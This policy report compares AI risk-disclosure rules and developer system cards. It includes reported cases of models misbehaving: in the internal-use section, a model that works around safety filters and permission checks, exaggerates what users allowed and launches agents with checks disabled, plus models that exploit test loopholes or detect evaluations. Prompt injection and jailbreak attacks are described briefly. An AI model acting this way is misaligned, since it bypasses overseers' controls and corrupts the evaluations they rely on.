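Binding rules can cover a broad range of risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the EU AI Act, which the EU Code puts into practice, includes harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. The act's preamble also mentions bias, discrimination and privacy, as the same paper noted.

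The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to always assess weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. To find other systemic risks, a company lists the risks its model might pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination and privacy. It then examines the nature and source of each one and decides which are systemic. Only systemic risks receive a full analysis and a decision about whether they are acceptable.

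This process will probably exclude many ordinary harms. The Code treats a risk as systemic only if it is "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination also occurs with weak models, so Marlow could argue that it is not specific to powerful ones and assess it no further.

CDT disputes that argument. It cites research showing that larger models can become more prejudiced against African-American English even as they get better at understanding it. It also argues that a model's reach matters, because a flaw in a model that many products use affects far more people. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's commissioner for technology, argues that once the EU has classed a model as posing systemic risk, its provider should have to assess risks to fundamental rights, with no further test of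 whether those risks are significant.

These objections concerned the third draft of the Code, from March 2025, which made such risks optional. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final text is somewhat stronger. Companies must draw on the longer list of examples and describe in the Model Report how they identified risks of each type, including risks to fundamental rights. The AI Office can therefore see whether Marlow considered discrimination and ask why it went no further. But the final Code kept the capability test, and a risk that fails it need not appear in any public summary.

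EU law therefore requires companies to consider more, and tell the regulator more, than the American state laws do. Its requirements for what companies must publish about a model are much closer to those of the state laws.

### Two test cases

Suppose Osprey gives good medical advice in English and noticeably worse advice in Bengali. This is a fairness risk, because the model works less well for one group of people. It is also a safety risk, because bad medical advice can injure someone.

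SB 53 requires Marlow to list the languages Osprey supports but not to report how well it performs in each, so Marlow could list Bengali without warning that Osprey handles it poorly. The risk assessments would not cover the problem either, because the harm would fall on patients one at a time and not in a single catastrophe. A developer that followed either the White House or the Hiroshima text would disclose the problem, because both call for reporting on important performance limits and effects on fairness. Under the EU Code, Marlow would have to consider it as a possible risk to public health and non-discrimination. But poor Bengali is a lack of ability, so Marlow could easily argue that it is not specific to highly capable models.

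Suppose a user gets Osprey to repeat a stranger's address and medical history, which the model memorised from its training data. The Hiroshima code deals with this privacy risk most directly. Under the code, reports should discuss threats to personal data, and Action 11 suggests testing and further training so that systems "do not divulge confidential or sensitive data". The White House text mentions privacy only as a research priority, so a signatory could more easily leave this risk out of a report. SB 53 does not cover it.

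In the EU, Marlow would have to consider privacy under the Code but could again decide that the risk was not systemic. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may also require an impact assessment, but Marlow would not have to publish it. According to CDT, how the GDPR applies to AI models is still under discussion, and regulators judge case by case whether a model is anonymous enough to fall outside the law.

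None of the four instruments in the table would require Marlow to publish an assessment of either problem. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, might if Marlow ran a large enough service.

### The Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, take steps to reduce them, pay for independent audits, and publish reports on what they found. The risks include illegal content, as well as harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

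On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so in early December 2026 it did not yet have to assess these risks. The public will probably wait much longer to see the first assessment, possibly until 2028, because the DSA lets a company publish its assessment up to three months after it receives the auditor's report.

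It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. She adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI protection from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the assessment could cover more. They note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations do not involve a web search. The DSA requires companies to assess their services' "related systems", which could include the chat function. Even if the chat function is excluded, they argue, OpenAI would have to examine how the underlying model selects, ranks and cites sources when assessing search.

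If Osprey ran a service with ChatGPT's designation, this dispute would affect both test cases. The assessment would fairly clearly cover bad medical advice in Bengali if the chatbot had searched the web before answering. A stranger's medical history recalled from training data would not come from a search, so the assessment might cover it only if the chat function counts as a related system.

The DSA can also apply to generative AI within a service that the Commission designated for other reasons. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using its rights under the act to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

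An initial analysis cited by CDT found that the first published DSA assessment reports focused on risks created by users and paid too little attention to the design of the services. A report on ChatGPT with the same focus would leave out most of what it should cover, because the model, not its users, writes the answers.

CDT also argued in 2025 that the DSA could not fill the gap left by the Code, because it applies only to developers that also run a very large platform or search engine. That limit no longer excludes OpenAI, but it can still exclude a company that sells its model mainly through other businesses' products. Such a model could reach as many people as ChatGPT without any one service passing the threshold of 45 million users.

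### What developers report about social harm

Most of what developers publish on these subjects is therefore voluntary, and they publish little. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models, along with 248 later sources, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. It scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A report got 0 if it did not mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

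Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for outside evaluations. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject. A study of bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. Even on its own, though, the developers' average is low, since it is below the score for a vague mention.

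The study gives average scores for each quarter. Weighted by the number of models, they produce the following yearly averages:

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38 models) | 2024 (74 models) | 2025, to September (47 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
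| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Environmental cost | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Financial cost | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell the most. Reporting on bias fell in 2024 and did not recover over the following year as a whole, though its score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied. That quarter included only 11 models, so the rise may reflect which companies released models then. Reporting on privacy fell little because developers had never reported much about it.

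The mix of companies also changes from year to year, so the trend within individual companies is better evidence of a decline. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

Company averages differed on the risks in the two test cases. On unequal performance, which would include the Bengali problem, Cohere averaged 2.0, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67. On privacy, Google averaged 1.27, OpenAI 0.47, Anthropic 0.11 and Mistral zero.

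In ten interviews, people who work for model developers gave reasons for the gaps. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that companies downplay it in the current political climate. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or "if regulation forces us". Others described a lack of staff and good tests. One interviewee suggested that sensitive content gets more attention because companies see offensive output as a threat to their reputation.

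The researchers assessed how much detail a report gave, not whether the underlying test was sound. They also left out joint evaluations on subjects such as biosecurity. The study therefore cannot show whether developers moved effort from social harms to catastrophic ones, although the state laws might encourage that shift.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, similarly found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but few publish results on responsible-AI tests. AI News, a trade publication, reported that most frontier models in the index had no results on fairness, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI tests it tracked. These models date from late 2025, and several newer ones have come out since. The law firm Burges Salmon adds that companies also test internally, so a blank entry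 does not mean a company ignored the subject. However, outsiders cannot compare internal tests that are not published.

### Narrow or broad duties

The legislature's findings in California's SB 53 give two reasons for a narrow law. The law should warn the public about serious harm from "the very most advanced" systems, and it should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Severity is the stronger reason. A company can often correct a biased model after someone complains, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, a better report the following year won't help the people who died. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter also favour a narrow scope, and asked the Commission to state that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

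American legislators may also have a legal reason not to require developers to publish an opinion on whether a model is fair. The free-speech objection to SB 53's risk summaries could apply to that requirement too.

Cost is a good reason to spare a company like Tarn, which may have few people to run extra tests. Reuel and colleagues favour more reporting but warn that new requirements could burden small developers disproportionately. Cost is a much weaker reason to spare a large developer, which already has to write a report for each new frontier model.

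Supporters of narrow duties can also argue that fairness is hard to measure. One interviewee in the study said that bias depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it. Burges Salmon notes that fairness may mean different things in health care and in consumer products. Two developers that publish fairness scores may also have used different prompts or settings. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, proposes "Fairness Cards" that would disclose these choices and report each group's results and how much they vary between runs.

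Catastrophic risks can also be hard to measure. There is no settled test for whether a model could escape human control, yet the EU Code requires companies to assess that risk. For systemic risks outside its four compulsory categories, the Code lets companies use other criteria when measurable risk levels are unsuitable. Difficulty measuring a risk is therefore a weak reason to leave it out of a report, and companies should report the uncertainty instead.

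The strongest defence of narrow AI laws is that other laws already deal with discrimination and privacy. The third draft of the EU Code relied on this argument. CDT replied that most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished products, not to the models inside them. A hospital that uses Osprey can test its chatbot in Bengali, but it can't retrain the model, and it may know little about the training data. The draft Code would have left much of the work of finding and fixing these problems to the organisations that use the models.

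A general duty to report on "fairness" would probably produce the vague paragraphs that scored 1 in the study. A narrower duty to report unequal performance would work better, at least for large developers. Marlow could put the same medical questions to Osprey in every language it lists as supported, have qualified speakers mark the answers, and publish the scores. Privacy would be harder to report on because, as Reuel and colleagues found, reliable methods for evaluating it are lacking. Marlow could at least describe how it tried to extract personal data from Osprey and what data it obtained.

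## What a release report contains and when it is due

Release reports can be long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. Both developers judged whether their model could help someone create a new biological weapon, so the two reports are a good test of whether readers can compare findings across companies.

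### The parts of a report

Developers arrange their reports differently, but most of the contents fall under nine headings.

| Part | Question it answers | What a reader needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Training description | What went into the model? | Sources and dates of the data, and whether test questions could have been in it |
| Intended and excluded uses | What is the model for? | Specific exclusions and known weak spots, such as particular languages |
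| Capability tests | How well does it work? | The same settings for every model compared |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Could it help cause a disaster? | The version tested, how hard the testers pushed it, how human experts score, and the danger line |
| Red-teaming | What happens when people try to make it misbehave? | Who attacked, with what access, and how many attempts they had |
| Bias and privacy tests | Does it treat groups unequally or reveal personal data? | Results for each group, and the methods used to extract data |
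| Safeguards | What stops a user from reaching a dangerous ability? | Results with and without the safeguards |
| Outside assessments | Has anyone else looked? | The time and access they had, and whether they published their own account |
| Release decision | Why did the company go ahead? | Who decided, by what rule, and what would have changed the decision |

The description of the training data is often vague. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. OpenAI refers to "diverse datasets". A reader can't tell from either description whether the model had already seen the answers to a test. OpenAI found a sign of this problem in a cybersecurity test on which Astra scored 100%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it was given and instead broke in using a different flaw it recalled from its training.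 OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated, and built a second version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ends.

Anthropic mostly refers readers to a separate policy for information about uses. It also warns that "output quality varies by language", the kind of warning Osprey's Bengali-speaking users would need, but it gives the results of its two multilingual tests almost 190 pages later.

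Capability tests take up about 40 pages of the same report. Anthropic usually takes its figures for competitors' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, so the test settings may differ. OpenAI warns that even scores in its own earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with Astra's, because it keeps changing its tests and grading.

For red-teaming, the number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the model will obey them. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would still have about an 88% chance of getting through at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts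 are not independent. OpenAI handles the problem better in its test of repeated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), where an attacker gets a set number of attempts and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

Bias gets much less space than capability. Anthropic devotes about seven pages to political even-handedness, election integrity, and a standard set of questions about social bias, compared with 27 to the model's welfare. No heading in its table of contents mentions privacy. OpenAI says in its description of training that it filters data to reduce personal information, but it does not estimate how much remains.

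To interpret the safeguards section, a reader has to know which version of the model the company tested. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the finished product's filters, on conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are higher than ordinary users would see. Anthropic tests Mythos for some purposes and Fable for others, and states which one it used.

An outside tester may publish its own figures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's previous model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The comparison shows readers what a good score looks like.

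The release decision is the hardest part to check. OpenAI published a summary of an internal report on Astra's safeguards, withholding details that could help attackers. An internal advisory group made a recommendation based on the full report, and the company's leaders then decided the safeguards were sufficient. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, so a Critical rating does not by itself prevent a release.

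### From threat to decision

Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 deals with two biological and chemical threats. In the first, the model helps someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to do this and applies safeguards accordingly. In the second, which Anthropic calls CB-2, the model helps a well-funded team create a new one. The obstacle for such a team is that very few people have the necessary expertise. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

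Nobody can test that directly without building a weapon, so Anthropic used a set of indirect tests. The main ones were these:

| Test | Mark for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts plan an attack with the model's help and rate how useful it was, from 0 to 4 | 4, help equal to that of a world-leading expert | Biologists' median was 2. Nobody gave a 4 |
| Biologists and AI specialists plan a defence against an engineered crop disease | Specialist teams | Generalists came close |
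| The model analyses and designs RNA sequences | 57 skilled human participants | Above the 75th percentile |
| The model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble | A simple use of ESM-2, an existing protein model | Above the mark |

In the first test, the experts used a version of the model without its usual refusals. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0, the score for help no better than a textbook or a simple web search.

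For the crop-disease exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models and had 16 hours to produce a plan. The two teams that included plant-disease experts scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three teams, and the best of those three outscored one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

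The RNA test measures a more specific skill. The model receives a set of sequences, each with a score from an unidentified laboratory measurement. It has to work out what drives the scores, predict them for other sequences, and design new sequences that score highly. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer time and eight attempts. Its average score was above the 75th percentile of human participants on both prediction and design, and one of its prediction attempts beat the best human.

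Results under these conditions probably understate what a patient user could achieve. Anthropic also ran the test with 24 hours of computer time and eight earlier graded attempts for the model to learn from, and the results improved on every measure. Anthropic had no comparable human results, since the participants never saw earlier attempts.

In the fourth test, the model predicts whether altered versions of the outer shell, or capsid, of AAV will still assemble properly. AAV is a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In the condition that counted, Mythos 5.1 outperformed a specialised protein model without having one to help it.

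Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold. It describes the AAV and RNA tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient", because designing a sequence is only one step towards a weapon. Anthropic gave more weight to the experience of the experts, who found that the model rarely produced new ideas, tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it, and made optimistic plans that it revised only when challenged. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses. A team without a real specialist might not catch these errors.

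This reasoning is plausible, and the experts' ratings support it. The crop-disease exercise is the weakest point in Anthropic's case, because it came closest to testing the threshold and the generalists nearly matched the specialists. However, the specialists were not world-leading, and planning a defence is different from making a weapon. The experts also used a version without refusals, which Anthropic suspects had more pronounced weaknesses than the finished model. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

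Anthropic judged both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold, but still restricted their help with sensitive biology more than it does for weaker models. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The report contains no rule connecting the evidence to the verdict, such as how many experts would have to give the model a 4 before Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold.

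### The same risk in a second report

OpenAI also concluded that its model, Astra, falls below Critical, the company's highest threshold for biology. A model would reach that threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model can replace a leading specialist. A model that greatly speeds up an expert's work but can't replace that expert might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

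Both companies used an AAV test from Dyno Therapeutics, so this should be the easiest place to compare them.

| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences to predict | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Examples with answers supplied | None | 5,000 |
| Information from a protein model | None | Supplied |
| Web access | No | Yes |
| Task | Estimate the chance that each capsid assembles | Predict how well each capsid packages its genetic cargo |
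| Measure | AUROC | Spearman correlation |
| Mark | Beat a simple use of ESM-2 | 0.600 |
| Outcome | Above the mark | 0.528, below the mark |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen capsid that works than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Converting one measure into the other requires the underlying predictions.

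Mythos passed and Astra did not because OpenAI set a higher mark than Anthropic, so the two results don't show that Mythos is better at this task. Astra easily beat ESM-2, which scored 0.288 on OpenAI's version, and would have passed a mark like Anthropic's, though it had 5,000 examples to learn from.

OpenAI's other three tests at this level are new and have no counterpart in Anthropic's report. In them, the model has to predict how mutations affect a human protein, how well bat coronaviruses enter cells from different mammals, and how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Astra scored below OpenAI's mark on all three. OpenAI set the marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes them as preliminary. It gives no scores for people attempting the same tasks, so a reader can't tell whether Astra is worse than a good scientist or whether nobody could reach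 the marks.

The two companies also draw their conclusions differently. OpenAI reasons that Astra is not Critical because it did not reach any of the marks. Mythos 5.1 reached marks on both of its automated tests for new weapons, but Anthropic used expert judgement to conclude that it was below the threshold. OpenAI's method might have given a different answer for Mythos, although Anthropic intended its marks to show notable ability, not to determine whether a model had reached the threshold.

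Refusals also complicate the results, most visibly in the tests for known weapons. A model scores nothing on a question it refuses, so its score can understate what it knows. On a set of virology questions from SecureBio, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. SecureBio tested an earlier version, excluded refused questions, and got 57.8%. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1 and says that several of its scores in this group come from the version without refusals. All these figures are well above the human experts' average of 22.1%, so the differences don't affect the conclusion here.

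In another test, whether Astra reached the threshold depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI asked it 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and set the threshold at 80%. Astra scored 63.33% without the adjustment for refusals and 90.00% with it. A report that gave only the first score would have been accurate but misleading. OpenAI reports both and uses the more cautious one.

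### A standard for reporting tests

McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They argue that reports often give outsiders too little information to assess a test's quality. The standard's 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat a test relates to, how the test works, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the results of humans or other models, and how the developer interpreted the results. The standard also includes examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to grade a published report.

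*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three frontier model reports from spring 2025. The standard did not exist when developers wrote those reports, so the comparison shows what they chose to include without a checklist.

The two reports from September 2026 do well on many of the subjects STREAM covers. For three of its tests for known weapons, OpenAI gives the number of questions and the number of experts who supplied the human scores, such as 156 questions and 12 experts for a test on correcting laboratory protocols. Anthropic gives the time limits, computing resources and number of attempts for its AAV and RNA tests. OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in a test that it is retiring. Astra had to pick out working proteins from groups of five without being told how many worked, but a setting in the test environment included the phrase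 "single_true", and some versions of the model inferred from it that each group had only one.

Both reports are weaker on interpretation because OpenAI's marks are provisional and Anthropic has no stated rule. STREAM would help only partly with Anthropic's report, because the first version of STREAM concentrates on benchmarks, which are tests with fixed questions and scoring, while Anthropic relied most on experts working freely with the model.

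Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability. A complete account of the test conditions would help outsiders look for these problems, but the score could still be wrong.

### What counts as a release

A reader can judge a report only once it exists, and in 2025 three leading developers released well-known models without one.

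Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card in mid-April. Google said that the March version was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available, but subscribers to its app could already use it. A fuller technical report came out in June.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 with no system card. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also launched a web page of safety-test results that included the model's scores. The page did not give a full account of the risks or of the decision to release the model.

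xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as one of the most capable models in the world, so it could hardly argue that the model was behind the frontier. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a model card until 20 August, six weeks after the release.

Google's reason is weak, because a model's risks to its users don't depend on whether the company calls it experimental. OpenAI's reason is better, because a model that is less capable than its predecessors probably adds little catastrophic risk, and readers would learn little from a full set of biological tests. But a weaker model can still be biased or leak personal data, and GPT-4.1 was a new product that businesses were about to build on. A short report on bias and data leaks would have answered the objection about cost.

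Developers have since published reports in similar cases. Anthropic issued a full system card for Claude Sonnet 5 even though the model did not advance the company's frontier. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 while only a small group of trusted partners could use it, in a limited preview that the American government had requested. Delays like Google's and xAI's would probably break California's SB 53 today if the models were above the law's computing threshold.

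The cases suggest defining a release as the point when people outside the company can first use a model for their own purposes, whatever the company calls the version. Giving partners a preview would count as a release, but giving the model to testers hired to examine it would not. The report's contents could still depend on the model, with fewer dangerous-capability tests for one that is clearly behind the frontier.

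### What counts as a material change

Developers also change models after release, often without changing the name. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while users of its coding tool, Codex, kept the July versions. For a time, two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use. OpenAI distinguished the versions by month and published a new system card for the August models, even though it put both in the same high-risk categories for biology and cyberattack as the earlier versions.

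OpenAI covered later additions to the GPT-6 family in appendices to the Astra report rather than in separate reports. On 22 September, it added an appendix about two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Anyone looking for a report on GPT-6 Sol would have to know to look inside Astra's. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and published a new system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through that card section by section, and the numbering largely matches that of the 5.1 card, which makes it easier to see what changed.

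A sensible reading is that a change is material if it would alter information that readers rely on, such as a risk rating, a test result, a safeguard or an excluded use. Osprey's August version would qualify because it refuses fewer requests. A faster version with the same behaviour would not, but Marlow would have to repeat at least some of the tests to know that the behaviour was the same.

The main argument against a strict rule is that developers update their models constantly, and a 200-page report each time could delay useful fixes. An addendum would usually be enough if it explained what had changed and which tests the developer had repeated. Developers should also explain changes to the report itself. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. It recorded the correction in a dated change log, so customers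 who had relied on the first figures could see that they had changed.

### Models used only inside the company

A reporting duty that begins at release does not cover models kept inside the company, such as one of the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack. A report due at that model's release would have come after the attack, if at all.

Internal use can also carry risks that a release report is badly suited to describe, because the report mostly covers the finished product. Employees may work with versions that don't refuse requests, and a model that writes a company's code may have access to its security systems and to other models. Anthropic treats this as a separate threat, in which people rely heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets and can act without their noticing.

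Developers published more about internal use in 2026. In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyberattack abilities. A later update described some of OpenAI's preparations but left the details of its safety testing for the system card, so the public saw most of the evidence only once the model was on sale.

The Astra report has a short section on safeguards for internal deployment. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It also limited access at first and paused work that did not meet the new rules. The section doesn't include how long staff had used Astra before these safeguards were in place.

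Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 includes results from the company's own monitoring. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found these events in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 10,000 events in 100 million outputs.

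Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the document best suited to internal models. It covers the company's models together and has sections on unreleased models, the review a model goes through before staff can use it, and how internal use is monitored. Alongside Mythos 5, it assesses "Model 2", presumably a model that Anthropic had not released. The report is closer to an organisation-level report than to a system card, and it doesn't depend on a launch date.

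The public version of the report omits many of Anthropic's measurements of how much AI speeds up its research, because Anthropic considers them sensitive. The report also describes the situation on 15 July 2026, so a model that staff began using the next day might not appear until the following edition. Officials could learn about such a model sooner from California's confidential filings, but the public could not. Requiring companies to publish a short notice when they first put a new frontier model to extensive internal use would inform the public too. The notice could give the model's risk ratings and the safeguards in place without its name or technical details.

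## How much developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both published long reports on their September 2026 models, but two companies are a small sample. Researchers have measured disclosure across the industry by counting the facts that companies publish about their models, looking for public evidence that companies kept their promises to the White House, and checking companies' accounts of changes to their safety frameworks against the old and new versions.

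### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team based at Stanford University has run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. For the third edition, from December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company's main model. A company gets one point for each disclosure that meets a written standard. The indicators cover three areas:

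- 34 "upstream" indicators on what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power, energy and the people who label data;
- 30 on the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release;
- 36 "downstream" indicators on who uses the model, which uses the company forbids, and how it deals with incidents.

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

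| Company | Model | Total, out of 100 | Points on risks, out of 5 | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 5 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 2 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 3 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 2 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 3 | Company |
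| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 1 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 | Index team |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0 | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | Index team |

Wan and colleagues give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in some places, but the totals above produce the published average. The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba follow from other averages in the study.

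The total score is a poor measure of how openly a company discusses risks. Only five indicators cover risks and five cover safeguards, while others cover subjects that have little to do with risk, such as the water used in training or the company's organisation chart. Writer came second overall with two points on risks, while OpenAI came seventh with three.

Companies disclosed much more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed tests of capability, but only four disclosed tests of risk at release. Nine listed the risks they had considered, seven gave thresholds for unacceptable risk, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its capability tests, so readers couldn't tell how much of a model's performance came from memorisation. Wan and colleagues suggest that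 companies disclose more about capabilities because good scores help sell a model, whereas a published risk could be used against the company in court.

IBM was the only company to get all 34 upstream points. It disclosed, for example, that one of its Granite 3 models cost about $10 million to build. Stanford CRFM's web page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses averaged around five times as many upstream points as the rest. Business customers take on some of a model's risk when they build it into a product, so they have more reason to ask what went into it. A company with a fairly cheap model probably also has fewer secrets to protect than one building frontier models.

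The five largest American developers in the table, apart from IBM and xAI, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence, saying the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods.

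### One indicator in full

A developer earns the point for the "Risks evaluation" indicator if it tested the model's risks before release and disclosed the results when it released the model. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point.

IBM, for example, disclosed enough by reporting scores from a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better, for seven kinds of harm: explicit content (0.85), deception (0.87), discrimination (0.85), harmful information (0.86), violence (0.86), substance abuse (0.84) and leaks of personal information (0.81).

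IBM's disclosure covers discrimination and privacy, which many release reports neglect. But readers can't tell from it whether 0.81 is a good score for leaks of personal information, or how often an ordinary user would see such a leak. The figures are also labeled Granite 3.0, although the index lists IBM's model as Granite 3.3. The index gives this disclosure one point, the same as it would give a system card with many pages of tests.

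The wording about release also affects scoring. Google did not earn the point, perhaps because it published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model became available.

Only IBM met a separate indicator for disclosing the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the risk tests. The index therefore gives some credit for quality, but it does so through additional yes-or-no questions, so a thorough test and a superficial one score the same if both meet the standard.

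### How the team gathered the information

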